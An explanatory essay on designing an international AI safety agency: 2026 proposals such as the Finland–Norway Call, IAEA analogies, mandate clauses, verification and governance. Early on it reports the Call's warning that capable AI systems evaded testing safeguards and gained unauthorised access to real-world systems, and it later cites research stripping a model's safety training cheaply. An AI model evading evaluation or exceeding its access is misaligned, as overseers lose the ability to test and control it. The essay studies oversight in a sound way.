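# Designing an international AI safety agency: mandate, leadership and staff

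## The proposals for an international AI agency and the parts of such a body

An international AI safety agency would be an organisation of states that sets safety standards for the most capable AI models, checks whether companies and governments follow them, and brings governments together when the risks rise. No such organisation exists as of December 2026. Researchers, companies and heads of government have proposed one in various forms since 2023. They usually have in mind the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body in Vienna that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and watches for its diversion to weapons. Most of the proposals concern the agency's tasks, with much less about who would run it, who would work there and who could overrule its chief official.

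### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, Alexander Stubb, President of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, Prime Minister of Norway, launched the most prominent proposal, a joint appeal on "frontier" AI, the usual term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The full text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), warns that capable systems have recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. The signatories ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment, and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and ensure that countries in every region have access to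 expertise and trusted evaluation. They ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The Call gives no further detail about the institution, and each function can be read in a weak or a strong sense. Standards could be voluntary technical norms or rules that bind the members. Verification means using access and evidence to check whether a state or company is keeping its commitments. An agency could "enable" it by sending its own inspectors, accrediting private evaluators, or only publishing test methods. A capability threshold is a measured level of AI ability at which an agreed duty or consultation begins. The signatories do not specify the level, who would measure it, or what states would do once they had convened.

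Some press coverage went further than the Call's text. The Swiss financial site cash.ch reported in *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the institution would set binding standards and carry out checks itself, and the Hindustan Times (2026) placed it under the UN framework. The text does not use the word "binding" or place the institution inside the UN. The Hindustan Times was more accurate in noting that the Call creates no agency, specifies no thresholds and sets up no mandatory global testing regime. Støre himself compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), which suggests that he had the stronger reading of verification in mind. But the document that his fellow leaders signed does not commit them to that reading, and it does not cover the institution's head, staff, budget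 or any power to compel a company or a state.

Twenty-two people signed at the launch, on behalf of 20 states and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies, in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). That is about a sixth of the UN's 193 members, and neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories. Endorsing is also easy, since on the agency it commits a government only to exploring the idea.

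Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, objected that this approach wastes time. According to cash.ch, he argued that governments are losing control of the companies rather than of the technology, and that the companies could carry on undisturbed during the years it takes to reach a worldwide agreement. He said the European Union and the United States could instead enforce existing laws, including those against computer intrusion, and threaten executives with prison and their firms with fines in the billions. He is right that an agreement takes years. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA's statute entered into force three and a half years later, in July 1957. Spielkamp's remedy could start sooner, but it would leave enforcement to the few jurisdictions with power over the leading developers, and other governments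 would depend on their willingness to act. His objection therefore seems a good argument against waiting for an agency, but a weaker one against building it.

### From the suggestions of 2023 to the Bridgetown summit

The idea was three years old when Stubb and Støre took it up. In mid-2023, as TRT World reported at the time, OpenAI suggested that a body like the IAEA could restrict the deployment of AI systems, vet compliance with safety standards and track the use of computing power. A month later UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would favour an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, but added that "only member states can create it, not the Secretariat of the United Nations". Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, also supported the idea. OpenAI's list went further in some respects than the Call of 2026, which mentions neither limits on deployment nor the tracking of computing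 power.

Cyprus Mail's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026) reports that the UN set up a 39-member advisory body in 2023. The General Assembly later appointed a 40-member scientific panel, which, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, is to assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Since July 2025, China has pursued its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Guterres welcomed the Call on the day of its launch and repeated its wording about an institution, in a post reproduced in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The next day, in his last address to the General Assembly, he instead asked for a "multilateral AI risk management framework" with credible and independent oversight.

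Two meetings in November made further progress, but neither created an agency. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the first in Paris, where heads of state and government and AI companies signed a declaration on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to accountability for everyone in the AI industry according to their role, and to sharing information about serious incidents. Developers also agree to build in ways to shut down models within their control, even during training. National authorities keep oversight of safety standards. The closest the declaration comes to a new institution is "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be", and only for incident reports. The published list has nine states and nine companies, including Anthropic,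 Microsoft and OpenAI. Gill counted 17 states and 10 developers on 20 November, and three days later Macron claimed 18 leaders of states and 11 of AI companies in a video message that dpa-AFX reported. Britain and France, which were both missing from the Call's first list, are on the Paris list.

Macron's message went to the second meeting, the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados held on 23 November. There Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. By his closing press conference he was asking only that states "begin discussions". According to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*, the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic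 transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries in putting these into practice.

Before the summit, Gill described this framework as something that countries could use to build up their own safety infrastructure. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," Gill said. It is not an agency either. The hosts' closing statement was a political appeal with no firm funding, the Berliner Zeitung reported. Guterres hopes for initial pledges of about three billion dollars to a fund for AI capacity in poorer countries, but the statement names no donors. Either an agency or a group of national institutes could carry out independent oversight.

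Guterres's successor will inherit the request. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that Guterres said at Bridgetown he would urge his successor to pay particular attention to the control of AI. His term ends on 31 December 2026, and in early December the Security Council had still not agreed on a successor. One candidate, Olara Otunnu of Uganda, promised a special body to oversee the UN's own work on AI, as TASS's *UN secretary-general candidate proposes creating special body on AI* reported in September. Another candidate, Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA, is doubtful about copying it for AI. Legit.ng's *UN secretary-general race* reports that he told a town hall in July that "the diffuse way in which models are developed" made an IAEA for AI difficult, and that he preferred a collaborative platform for working out rules.

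Grossi's doubt deserves weight because he heads the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nuclear inspectors count a scarce physical material, whereas anyone who holds an AI model's files can copy them. OpenAI's 2023 suggestion to track computing power may be an answer, since the largest models are trained on hardware that inspectors can locate. Whether tracking it would be enough is disputed, but the dispute affects how much an agency could verify more than whether states could set one up.

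### The organs of an international organisation

Most international organisations have the same few parts, though the names vary. The founding treaty, also called a statute, charter, constitution or convention, is a contract between states that binds only those that ratify it. It sets out the organisation's mandate, meaning its objectives, tasks and powers, and divides the work among its organs. Every member state has a seat in the assembly, and usually one vote. Because assemblies are large and tend to meet once a year or less, a smaller governing board of member states directs the organisation between meetings. The secretariat is the permanent staff, which does the daily work under a head who may be called director-general, secretary-general or executive director.

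The IAEA's assembly is the General Conference, which meets every year. A 35-member Board of Governors directs the agency, and the Director General runs the secretariat under the board's authority.

The IAEA divides responsibility for handling suspected violations among its parts. An inspector who cannot account for some nuclear material reports to the Director General, who passes the report to the board. The board, made up of governments, decides whether the state has broken its obligations. If it has, the board informs the members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. Joining the IAEA does not by itself open a country's nuclear plants to inspection, so the inspector's right to be at the site comes from a separate safeguards agreement between the state and the agency.

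Applying the same sequence to AI reveals a gap in the Call. Suppose an evaluator on the agency's staff finds that a new model has crossed a threshold. The words "convene states" don't specify whether the head could summon the member states that afternoon or would first need a vote of the board. If a vote were required, the developer's home country might sit on the board and prefer to wait, so a single influential government could delay the warning.

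### Four legal forms

An agency could take several legal forms, which differ in how fast states can set them up and who ends up in charge.

A programme inside the UN needs no treaty of its own. The General Assembly created the UN Environment Programme by resolution in 1972; its staff are UN staff, and the General Assembly elects its executive director on the Secretary-General's nomination. This is a quick way to begin, but a General Assembly resolution cannot oblige a state to admit inspectors. (The UN system also includes specialised agencies, which have their own treaties and assemblies and work with the UN by agreement.)

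An independent treaty body is separate from the UN, although it may cooperate closely with it. One example is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, which was established by the Chemical Weapons Convention. States accept inspections when they join the convention. Of the four forms, an independent treaty body can have the strongest verification powers, but it takes the longest to negotiate and ratify.

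A club of states is easier to start, because a few governments can agree to meet. The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to combat money laundering. It has no founding treaty and only a small secretariat at the OECD in Paris, but governments far beyond its membership follow its standards because being on its public list of high-risk countries hurts business. States outside a club have no vote on the rules that affect them. Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley similarly complained at Bridgetown that small states often have no say in such rules.

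A network of national institutes is even looser. The signatories in Paris pointed to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science as a way to make test results more comparable between countries. Each institute in such a network still answers to its own government, so the network has no shared head to appoint or staff to protect.

The Call is compatible with all four. Since it asks states to build on existing mechanisms, a network or a club might come first and a treaty later. Companies could sign the Paris Declaration alongside governments because it is a political statement, but the members of a treaty organisation are ordinarily states, and a treaty normally applies to private developers through national law.

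### Why the design is a separate question

Most governments have not asked for an international AI safety agency, but its design is worth discussing now because the decision to join depends partly on it. A government deciding whether to let foreign inspectors into its leading laboratories will want to know who picks the inspectors and whom they answer to. States can also agree to create an agency and then give it a constitution that leaves it unable to act. In that text, the founders decide who can instruct the agency, who funds it, who staffs it and who can dismiss its head.

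The UN itself had trouble choosing a leader in the last weeks of 2026. Under Article 97 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, as the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General* explains. A candidate needs nine of the council's fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). In that poll, on 30 November, eleven members encouraged Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, but two of the four who discouraged her were permanent members, who could veto her. The Charter has no rule for a vacancy. Some diplomats were speculating that an under-secretary-general might act as caretaker, according to Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general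 as Dec 31 deadline nears*, but the UN had given no indication of what would happen on 1 January.

The UN Charter forbids the Secretary-General and the staff to take instructions from any government, and it gives the Secretary-General the power to appoint the staff. It lets the General Assembly divide the costs among the members, and a state that falls two years behind on its payments can lose its vote there. These payment rules have not secured the UN's income. The United States has sharply cut its funding and left several UN agencies, as the Cyprus Mail noted. The Charter contains no procedure for removing a Secretary-General.

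Such gaps and mistakes are hard to fix later because amending a treaty requires the consent of many of the states that benefit from the old rules. In 1999 the IAEA's members approved an amendment to enlarge the Board of Governors, but 25 years later too few of them had ratified it for it to take effect.

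## What the agency should be asked to do

Treaties are hard to amend, so the tasks that states give an agency at the start tend to last for decades. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and found that most were vague about the features an institution would need to do its job. Part of the problem is that a word like "oversight" can mean anything from publishing a report to closing a data centre.

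### Seven candidate tasks

Seven tasks come up repeatedly. To see how they differ, suppose that several companies are developing models that can find and exploit weaknesses in electricity grid software.

An agency that assesses the science would establish what AI models can do and how much danger they pose, without recommending a policy. The usual precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews research for governments and aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. An agency that sets standards has to go further and specify what developers should do, such as which tests to run before release and how well to protect a model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it).

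An agency can check compliance with a standard in two ways. It can audit regulators, examining whether each member state has adequate rules for its developers and applies them, or it can inspect companies, sending its own staff to examine the models and data centres. In the grid example, an auditor would ask the national authority for its test records, while an inspector would run the tests.

The agency's other tasks involve less policing. It would respond to incidents by warning other states and coordinating their defences once a model has attacked a grid or seems about to. It would research ways to build models that reliably refuse to carry out such attacks. It would also share access to AI and its benefits, so that countries without leading AI companies could use the same models to find and repair weaknesses in their own grids.

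Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, sorted a similar list into four model institutions and gave the main weaknesses of each. (Several of them worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which such institutions would oversee.) A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, but there is little research for it to assess, and governments might politicise its findings. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance, but international standard-setting is slow, and a frontier model may be outdated and widely available within a year. A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop advanced systems and share them, at the risk of spreading dangerous ones. An AI Safety Project would give researchers computing power and access to leading models, but companies might refuse access,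 and the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them. Ho and colleagues also list developing frontier AI and controlling its inputs, such as chips, neither of which is among the seven tasks above.

Maas and Villalobos divide the field into seven models: scientific assessment, forums where governments agree on norms, coordination of regulation, enforcement of standards or restrictions, emergency response, joint research, and distribution of benefits. Ho and colleagues' scheme has no separate institution for emergency response, and Maas and Villalobos found relatively few proposals for it. Yet the signatories of the Call want an institution that can convene states when AI models cross capability thresholds. That is close to emergency response, so they seem to have asked for the task that researchers have worked out least.

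### How later proposals combine the tasks

The proposal closest to the IAEA model comes from the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would develop standards, monitor and inspect, and promote research, access and benefit-sharing. He would build it in stages. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would first evaluate the leading models and share their results. States would then turn the common practices into standards, and audits of data centres would come last. Under a separate treaty, a state could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its system of regulation, which would put pressure on states to join.

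In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) give most of the work to the national institutes. Their "conditional AI safety treaty" would set a compute threshold, based on the number of calculations used to train a model. Above it, the institutes would evaluate each model during development, and accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and management. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the member states would have to ensure that development paused. Scholefield and colleagues add that an international body might carry out the inspections, because states would be less suspicious of it than of each other. They want the treaty to cover military models too, and think both the United States and China must join for it to be effective.

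Simon Chesterman and Wendy Hall, who both served on the UN's AI advisory body, propose a milder agency in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026). It would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments build up their regulators, and provide a forum for sharing information about frontier risks. A coalition of willing states could start it without waiting for the United States or China. Chesterman's earlier version, as Maas and Villalobos describe it, was tougher, with a red line against weapons that lack meaningful human control and against AI systems that people might be unable to control or contain.

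The most restrictive proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The team wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It expects that governments would spread the provisions over several agreements and describes its numerical thresholds as best guesses.

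| Proposal | Purpose | Main tasks | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Promote frontier AI and keep it safe and secure | Standards; monitoring and inspection; access and benefit-sharing | Would not seek to prevent frontier development |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Keep models above a compute threshold within acceptable risk | Evaluations by national institutes; audits of security and management; checks on the chip supply | States, not an agency, enforce a pause |
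| Chesterman and Hall | Spread the benefits of AI and reduce its risks | Evidence base; common standards; help for regulators; forum on frontier risks | Would not license every model |
| MIRI's draft | Prevent anyone from building superintelligence | Many control mechanisms, with numerical thresholds | Governments would negotiate the numbers and might keep them out of the treaty |

Belfield's agency would promote frontier development and MIRI's draft would prevent part of it, so founders would have to choose between them. But all four proposals depend on agreed ways of measuring what goes into a model or what it can do, and states could start developing these methods before they choose.

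### Auditing states or inspecting companies

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency in Montreal, oversees a dangerous industry by auditing national regulators rather than airlines. Its auditors examine whether a state's aviation authority has the laws, staff and procedures to supervise the country's airlines. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, but other states can put pressure on a negligent state by refusing entry to its airlines.

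Robert Trager and colleagues proposed the same arrangement for AI in 2023. The organisation they proposed would certify jurisdictions, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. According to Maas and Villalobos, Trager's group argues that this protects industrial secrets better than international inspection, because each state sets up its own regulator and foreign inspectors don't need to see the models. The organisation could also offer monitoring to governments that can't do it themselves.

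ICAO's method may suit AI less well than aviation. A government has good reason to want its own airlines to be safe, since its citizens fly on them. It may also want its AI developers to stay ahead of foreign rivals, and Ho and colleagues warn that such advantages could make states reluctant to regulate properly. An auditor can easily see that a country has no testing law, but would find it much harder to detect that officials have quietly decided not to apply the law to the country's leading developer. A regulator may also have no authority over the country's military laboratories.

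Direct inspection would also be more practical for AI than for airlines, because the agency could focus on what Belfield expects to be five to ten of the biggest companies. He describes the choice between auditing states and inspecting projects as a spectrum, and the IAEA does some of both. Besides its inspections, it sends advisory missions that assess how well a country's authorities protect nuclear material. Maas and Villalobos report that Stewart, a critic of the analogy, considers those missions a better model for AI than the inspections.

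A reasonable compromise would be for the agency to audit regulators and choose a few models each year for the national institute to retest while the agency's staff watch. Retesting would expose a lenient regulator sooner than an audit of its paperwork would, and the model weights would stay in the country.

### The "IAEA for AI" argument

Supporters of an IAEA for AI seldom set out their argument in full. It needs five premises:

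1. Frontier AI can do serious harm across borders, so every state has an interest in how other states control it.
2. States compete over AI and will not take each other's word, so someone has to verify what they do.
3. Verification is possible because building a frontier model takes equipment that inspectors can find and count.
4. The IAEA's record shows that an international body can do this kind of work.
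5. Enough states would join, because membership would bring them something they want.

Belfield answers three common objections, each to a different premise. One challenges the premise about shared interests, on the grounds that the leading states agreed on the scale of the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree on the danger from AI. He replies that governments already agree to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that evaluations will supply evidence on the rest. This reply seems to work well for scientific assessment, which doesn't require prior agreement. It is weaker for inspections, because states can accept the same evidence and still draw different conclusions about their interests. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works on the nuclear precedent. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Treaty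 on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They see no such basis for an AI agreement yet.

An AI safety agency can start work before the great powers agree on strict controls, though it will have less authority. States opened the IAEA in 1957, eleven years before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature.

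Belfield argues that inspectors could monitor the training of AI models, though he accepts the objection that they can't count the finished models, which are software. He expects that by 2030 the largest training run could use tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. On these figures, frontier training would be easier to find than a small enrichment plant.

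The premise about equipment holds for whoever reaches a new level of ability first, but not for those who copy or modify the result, and less and less for those who catch up later. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research by Qi and colleagues, who removed a model's safety training with as few as ten examples and for less than 20 cents, using too little computing to reach any compute threshold. It also notes that people can now run smaller models on consumer hardware. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model of fixed performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today could be matched for $10 million in two years and $1 million in four. Belfield concedes that his scenarios lose much of their point if developers no longer need ever larger concentrations of chips.

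The last of the three objections is that the IAEA has failed as a model. Belfield says most assessments find it remarkably successful and cites Maas and Villalobos, but this is weak support because they state that they did not always assess how effective their models were. The IAEA's record is mixed. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. The IAEA's members responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access in the states that accept it. This suggests that the inspectors had lacked legal powers more than skill, which is a reason to copy the 1997 version of the IAEA rather than the 1957 original.

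Slowness is a more serious problem than failure. Maas and Villalobos cite critics who note that the IAEA took four years after its founding to produce its first safeguards document, and forty to adopt the Additional Protocol. An AI agency that took even four years would be regulating models several generations old.

It is also doubtful that enough states would join. Drexel and Depp, whom Maas and Villalobos cite, think states would find such intense oversight too difficult to negotiate. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. Belfield's chip treaty could easily meet the same suspicion, particularly because he discusses it alongside a US-led project to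 build frontier AI.

The argument therefore supports an agency that monitors the largest training projects in the states that agree to it, but not one that controls AI in general. Hatz points out that an analogy can be valuable where it fails, because it is useful to learn that a successful policy for nuclear technology would not work for AI.

### The dual mandate

The IAEA's founders gave it a dual mandate to promote nuclear technology and guard against its dangers. Under Article II of its Statute, the agency is to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, so far as it is able, that its assistance does not serve a military purpose. Article III lists the functions the agency may carry out to meet these objectives. Most are promotional: assisting research, supplying materials and equipment, exchanging information and training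 scientists. The list also includes safeguards and safety standards.

Belfield wants a much broader version of this for AI. Article II makes the IAEA responsible for safeguarding only the assistance that it provides, supervises or controls. (Most of its inspection work today rests on later agreements under the NPT.) Belfield's agency would have a general duty to ensure, so far as it was able, that nobody develops or deploys frontier AI in an unsafe or insecure way, and aid would be attached to that duty.

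The argument for a dual mandate is that benefits attract states that have no frontier developers and would otherwise gain little from joining. Gomes cites a finding by Lehdonvirta and colleagues that only 30 countries have public cloud regions with specialised AI chips, and that China and the United States have nearly as many such regions as the rest of the world combined. Governments outside that group might see a pure safety agency as a club for restricting a technology they don't have. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by a largely Chinese group of experts and companies, also pairs safety with equal access for all countries. Belfield points out that 178 states belong to the IAEA, though that number doesn't show how many joined for the benefits.

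The case against having the agency promote AI is that promotion compromises oversight. An agency that has supplied a health ministry with a model will find it awkward to announce that the model is unsafe. Its staff may come to measure success by the number of projects they start. The US Atomic Energy Commission had this problem because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, until Congress split the two functions in 1974. AI poses a further danger, which Ho and colleagues raise about their Collaborative. The most useful systems are general-purpose, so an agency that distributes them widely may spread dangerous abilities too.

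The two sides are partly talking about different benefits. Training a country's evaluators, paying for its regulator's computing time and sharing test results strengthen oversight, but handing out frontier models, or the computing power to build them, gives the agency a stake in the technology's spread. A sensible mandate would include the help with oversight and leave the distribution of models and chips to a separate body, such as the fund for AI capacity that Guterres has proposed. The agency would then have less to offer new members, so its founders might give members priority at the fund.

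### Scientific assessment and enforcement

Founders must also decide whether the people who assess the science should trigger enforcement. Ho and colleagues think that an assessment body needs a clear buffer between its experts and policymakers. If a finding that "models of this kind can help to design pathogens" automatically obliged a state to halt its leading company, that state would fight over the wording.

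But outside assessors often lack data. Maas and Villalobos cite Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who warn that an international panel would find digital technologies much harder to study than the climate because access to company data is limited. An agency with inspectors would have much of that data, and withholding it from the scientists would make their assessments worse.

Scholefield and colleagues would have the same safety institutes set the threshold, evaluate the model and decide whether the risk is unacceptable. This is quick, but a government body could end up deciding whether to stop its own country's most valuable company. They partly acknowledge this flaw, citing Ziosi and colleagues, who explain that an institute may be able to carry out the most sensitive evaluations only on models from its own country, so other states would have to accept its results.

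Three judgements would be better made by separate bodies. The UN's existing scientific panel can assess what AI systems in general can do and how the risks are changing. The agency's technical staff can report whether a particular model has crossed a threshold. Governments, acting through the agency's political organs, can decide how to respond. The panel could use inspection data once the staff had removed the companies' secrets. No expert would then have to declare a risk "unacceptable", which is partly a political judgement.

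### Two mandate clauses and three cases

Small differences in wording can decide whether an agency is able to act. Consider a narrow clause, written for illustration:

> The Agency shall adopt standards for testing frontier AI models, audit the national authorities that oversee their developers, and convene its members when a national authority reports that a model has crossed a capability threshold.

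And a broad one:

> The Agency shall promote access to AI for all members and prevent the development or use of frontier AI that poses an unacceptable risk. To these ends it may inspect any developer in a member state, order a developer to pause its work, and supply members with computing resources and models.

Suppose first that a laboratory in a member state trains a model and uses it only inside the company, to write code for its successors. The company's tests show that the model has crossed the threshold for cyberattacks. Under the narrow clause, nothing happens until the national authority reports the model, and the authority may not know about it, because many rules apply only when a company releases a model. The agency's auditors could criticise that gap at their next visit, perhaps a year later. Under the broad clause, inspectors who had a reason to look could examine the model at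 once and order a pause, which the member state would have to enforce. But the company would argue that a model used only internally poses no unacceptable risk, however capable it is, and its government might agree.

The broad clause does better here, but a small addition would improve the narrow one a good deal. The addition could oblige national authorities to require reports on internal use, and allow the agency to ask those authorities questions without waiting for a report.

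Suppose a poorer member asks for computing time to adapt a freely available model to its languages, for use in rural clinics. Under the narrow clause, the agency could only show the country's regulator how to test the result. Under the broad clause, it could provide the computing time, but it would then have to choose among many such requests and check how recipients used what they were given. The IAEA's method of attaching safeguards to assistance would detect a recipient that used a large amount of computing power for something else. It would probably miss someone who took a few minutes to remove the model's safety training. A separate fund could handle this request, so that the agency would not have to judge its own projects.

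Finally, a company in a non-member state releases the weights of a powerful model for anyone to download. Neither clause binds the company or its government. The broad clause adds almost nothing, because the inspectors have no right to enter the country and a pause would not remove copies already on thousands of computers. The agency can still download the model, test it and warn its members. Read strictly, the narrow clause does not allow even the warning, since it lets the agency convene members only on a national authority's report. Adding the words "or when the Agency's own tests show" would solve that. Members could then decide on their defences, or on trade measures like those that Trager and colleagues propose. Gomes would urge caution about trade measures, because he argues that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative leads people to use them in secret.

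The powers to inspect and to order a pause matter mainly for internal use, and states will resist these powers most. Founders could begin with the narrow clause and its additions, and put inspection into an optional protocol like the one the IAEA's members adopted in 1997. States that want to reassure each other could then accept it without waiting for the rest.

### Changing the mandate without a new treaty

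Some of what the founders choose will soon be out of date, so the treaty itself should not fix a compute threshold. There is little agreement on the number even now. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for international agreements that set the threshold at 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ calculations, so the highest is ten thousand times the lowest.

The usual solution is a technical annex, which members can change by a simpler procedure than the treaty requires. ICAO's council adopts safety standards as annexes to the aviation convention, and they take effect unless a majority of member states disapprove. A state that cannot comply with a standard must notify the others. The MIRI team cites a looser arrangement under the NPT, which left technical details to each state's safeguards agreement.

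Changing an annex is faster than amending a treaty, but it can still be too slow. After the attempted murder of Sergei Skripal in Britain with a Novichok nerve agent in March 2018, the members of the chemical weapons organisation used a simplified procedure to add such agents to their list of controlled chemicals. They adopted the change in November 2019, and it took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack. Among the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, Miotti and Wasil propose that states meet at least once a year to revise the compute threshold, while Heim and Koessler propose revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. Only technical staff could keep up with the faster schedule. Members might therefore let the staff change numbers and test methods immediately, while keeping the right to reverse any change within, say, 90 days.

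The treaty should state that an annex can change how members carry out a duty but cannot create a new one. A government that agreed to report models above a threshold has not agreed to let inspectors in, and it would feel cheated if an annex required it to.

Larger questions need a review conference, where all the members meet at fixed intervals to examine how the treaty is working. The NPT's members hold one every five years. These conferences give states a regular occasion to propose new powers, but they can't force states to agree, and those of 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed final document. Five years is too long for AI. A conference every two years would be more useful, with the right to call an extra one after a serious incident.

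An expiry clause puts more pressure on the members, because a provision lapses unless they renew it. The NPT's founders limited the treaty to 25 years and left a conference to decide what would follow. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. Expiry makes it easier for a hesitant government to accept an intrusive power for a trial period, but it also helps any state that wants the power to end, since that state only has to prevent agreement. Applying expiry to the whole agency would be risky. The founders could instead apply it to particular powers, such as ordering a pause, and provide that a threshold the members fail to renew stays in force at the level the technical staff last recommended.

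## Who governs the agency and who pays for it

The power to inspect developers is of little use if the countries where they work don't join the agency. Most frontier models come from companies in the United States and China, and neither government was among the Call's first signatories. The founders therefore have to decide which states the agency is for before they can allocate votes and costs.

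### What governments have said

The United States rejects global regulation of AI but is willing to make agreements with China. In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). On 19 November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reported. The next day he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two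 presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Trump will bargain with China, the one country that could threaten the American lead, but he does not want other countries to vote on what American companies may do. An agency might interest him more if it verified a deal that Washington and Beijing had already made, since neither government is likely to trust the other's reports.

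China speaks more favourably of rules. Over the summer Xi called for more laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, Daily Sabah noted. In Shenzhen he told Trump that their countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes Xi at the White House on managing AI and keeping it under human control, although Trump had claimed before the September summit that China, like him, wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Neither of Xi's aims commits China to admitting foreign inspectors, and it is building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

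The Call's signatories have not agreed on where the institution should sit. Stubb told Politico, as DCNews reported, that he would prefer a body like the IAEA inside the UN but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody rejected it merely for being under the UN. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's coming G20 presidency would take up the subject, because those groups are more focused. Britain may do so, since Prime Minister Andy Burnham intends to put AI at the forefront of its 2027 presidency, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Canada's Mark Carney, another signatory, said in Shenzhen that the lack of global governance posed an "enormous risk".

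Smaller states want a say in the rules, as Mia Mottley of Barbados argued at Bridgetown, and they also want a share of the technology. The Call, which the leaders of Kenya and Moldova signed, asks for stronger oversight that does not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

These camps overlap. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the Call and, on 15 November, also joined the United States and six other countries in the San Francisco Declaration. That agreement is meant to protect AI supply chains, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). These three governments, at least, can work with Washington on chips and still want an institution that Washington opposes.

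### Universal membership or a smaller group

Universal membership, which lets any state join, gives the rules more legitimacy and leaves fewer places where a developer could move to escape them. It also brings in countries that have no frontier developers but would suffer from a cyberattack or an engineered disease. The drawback is that nearly 200 governments may agree only to rules that require very little of them.

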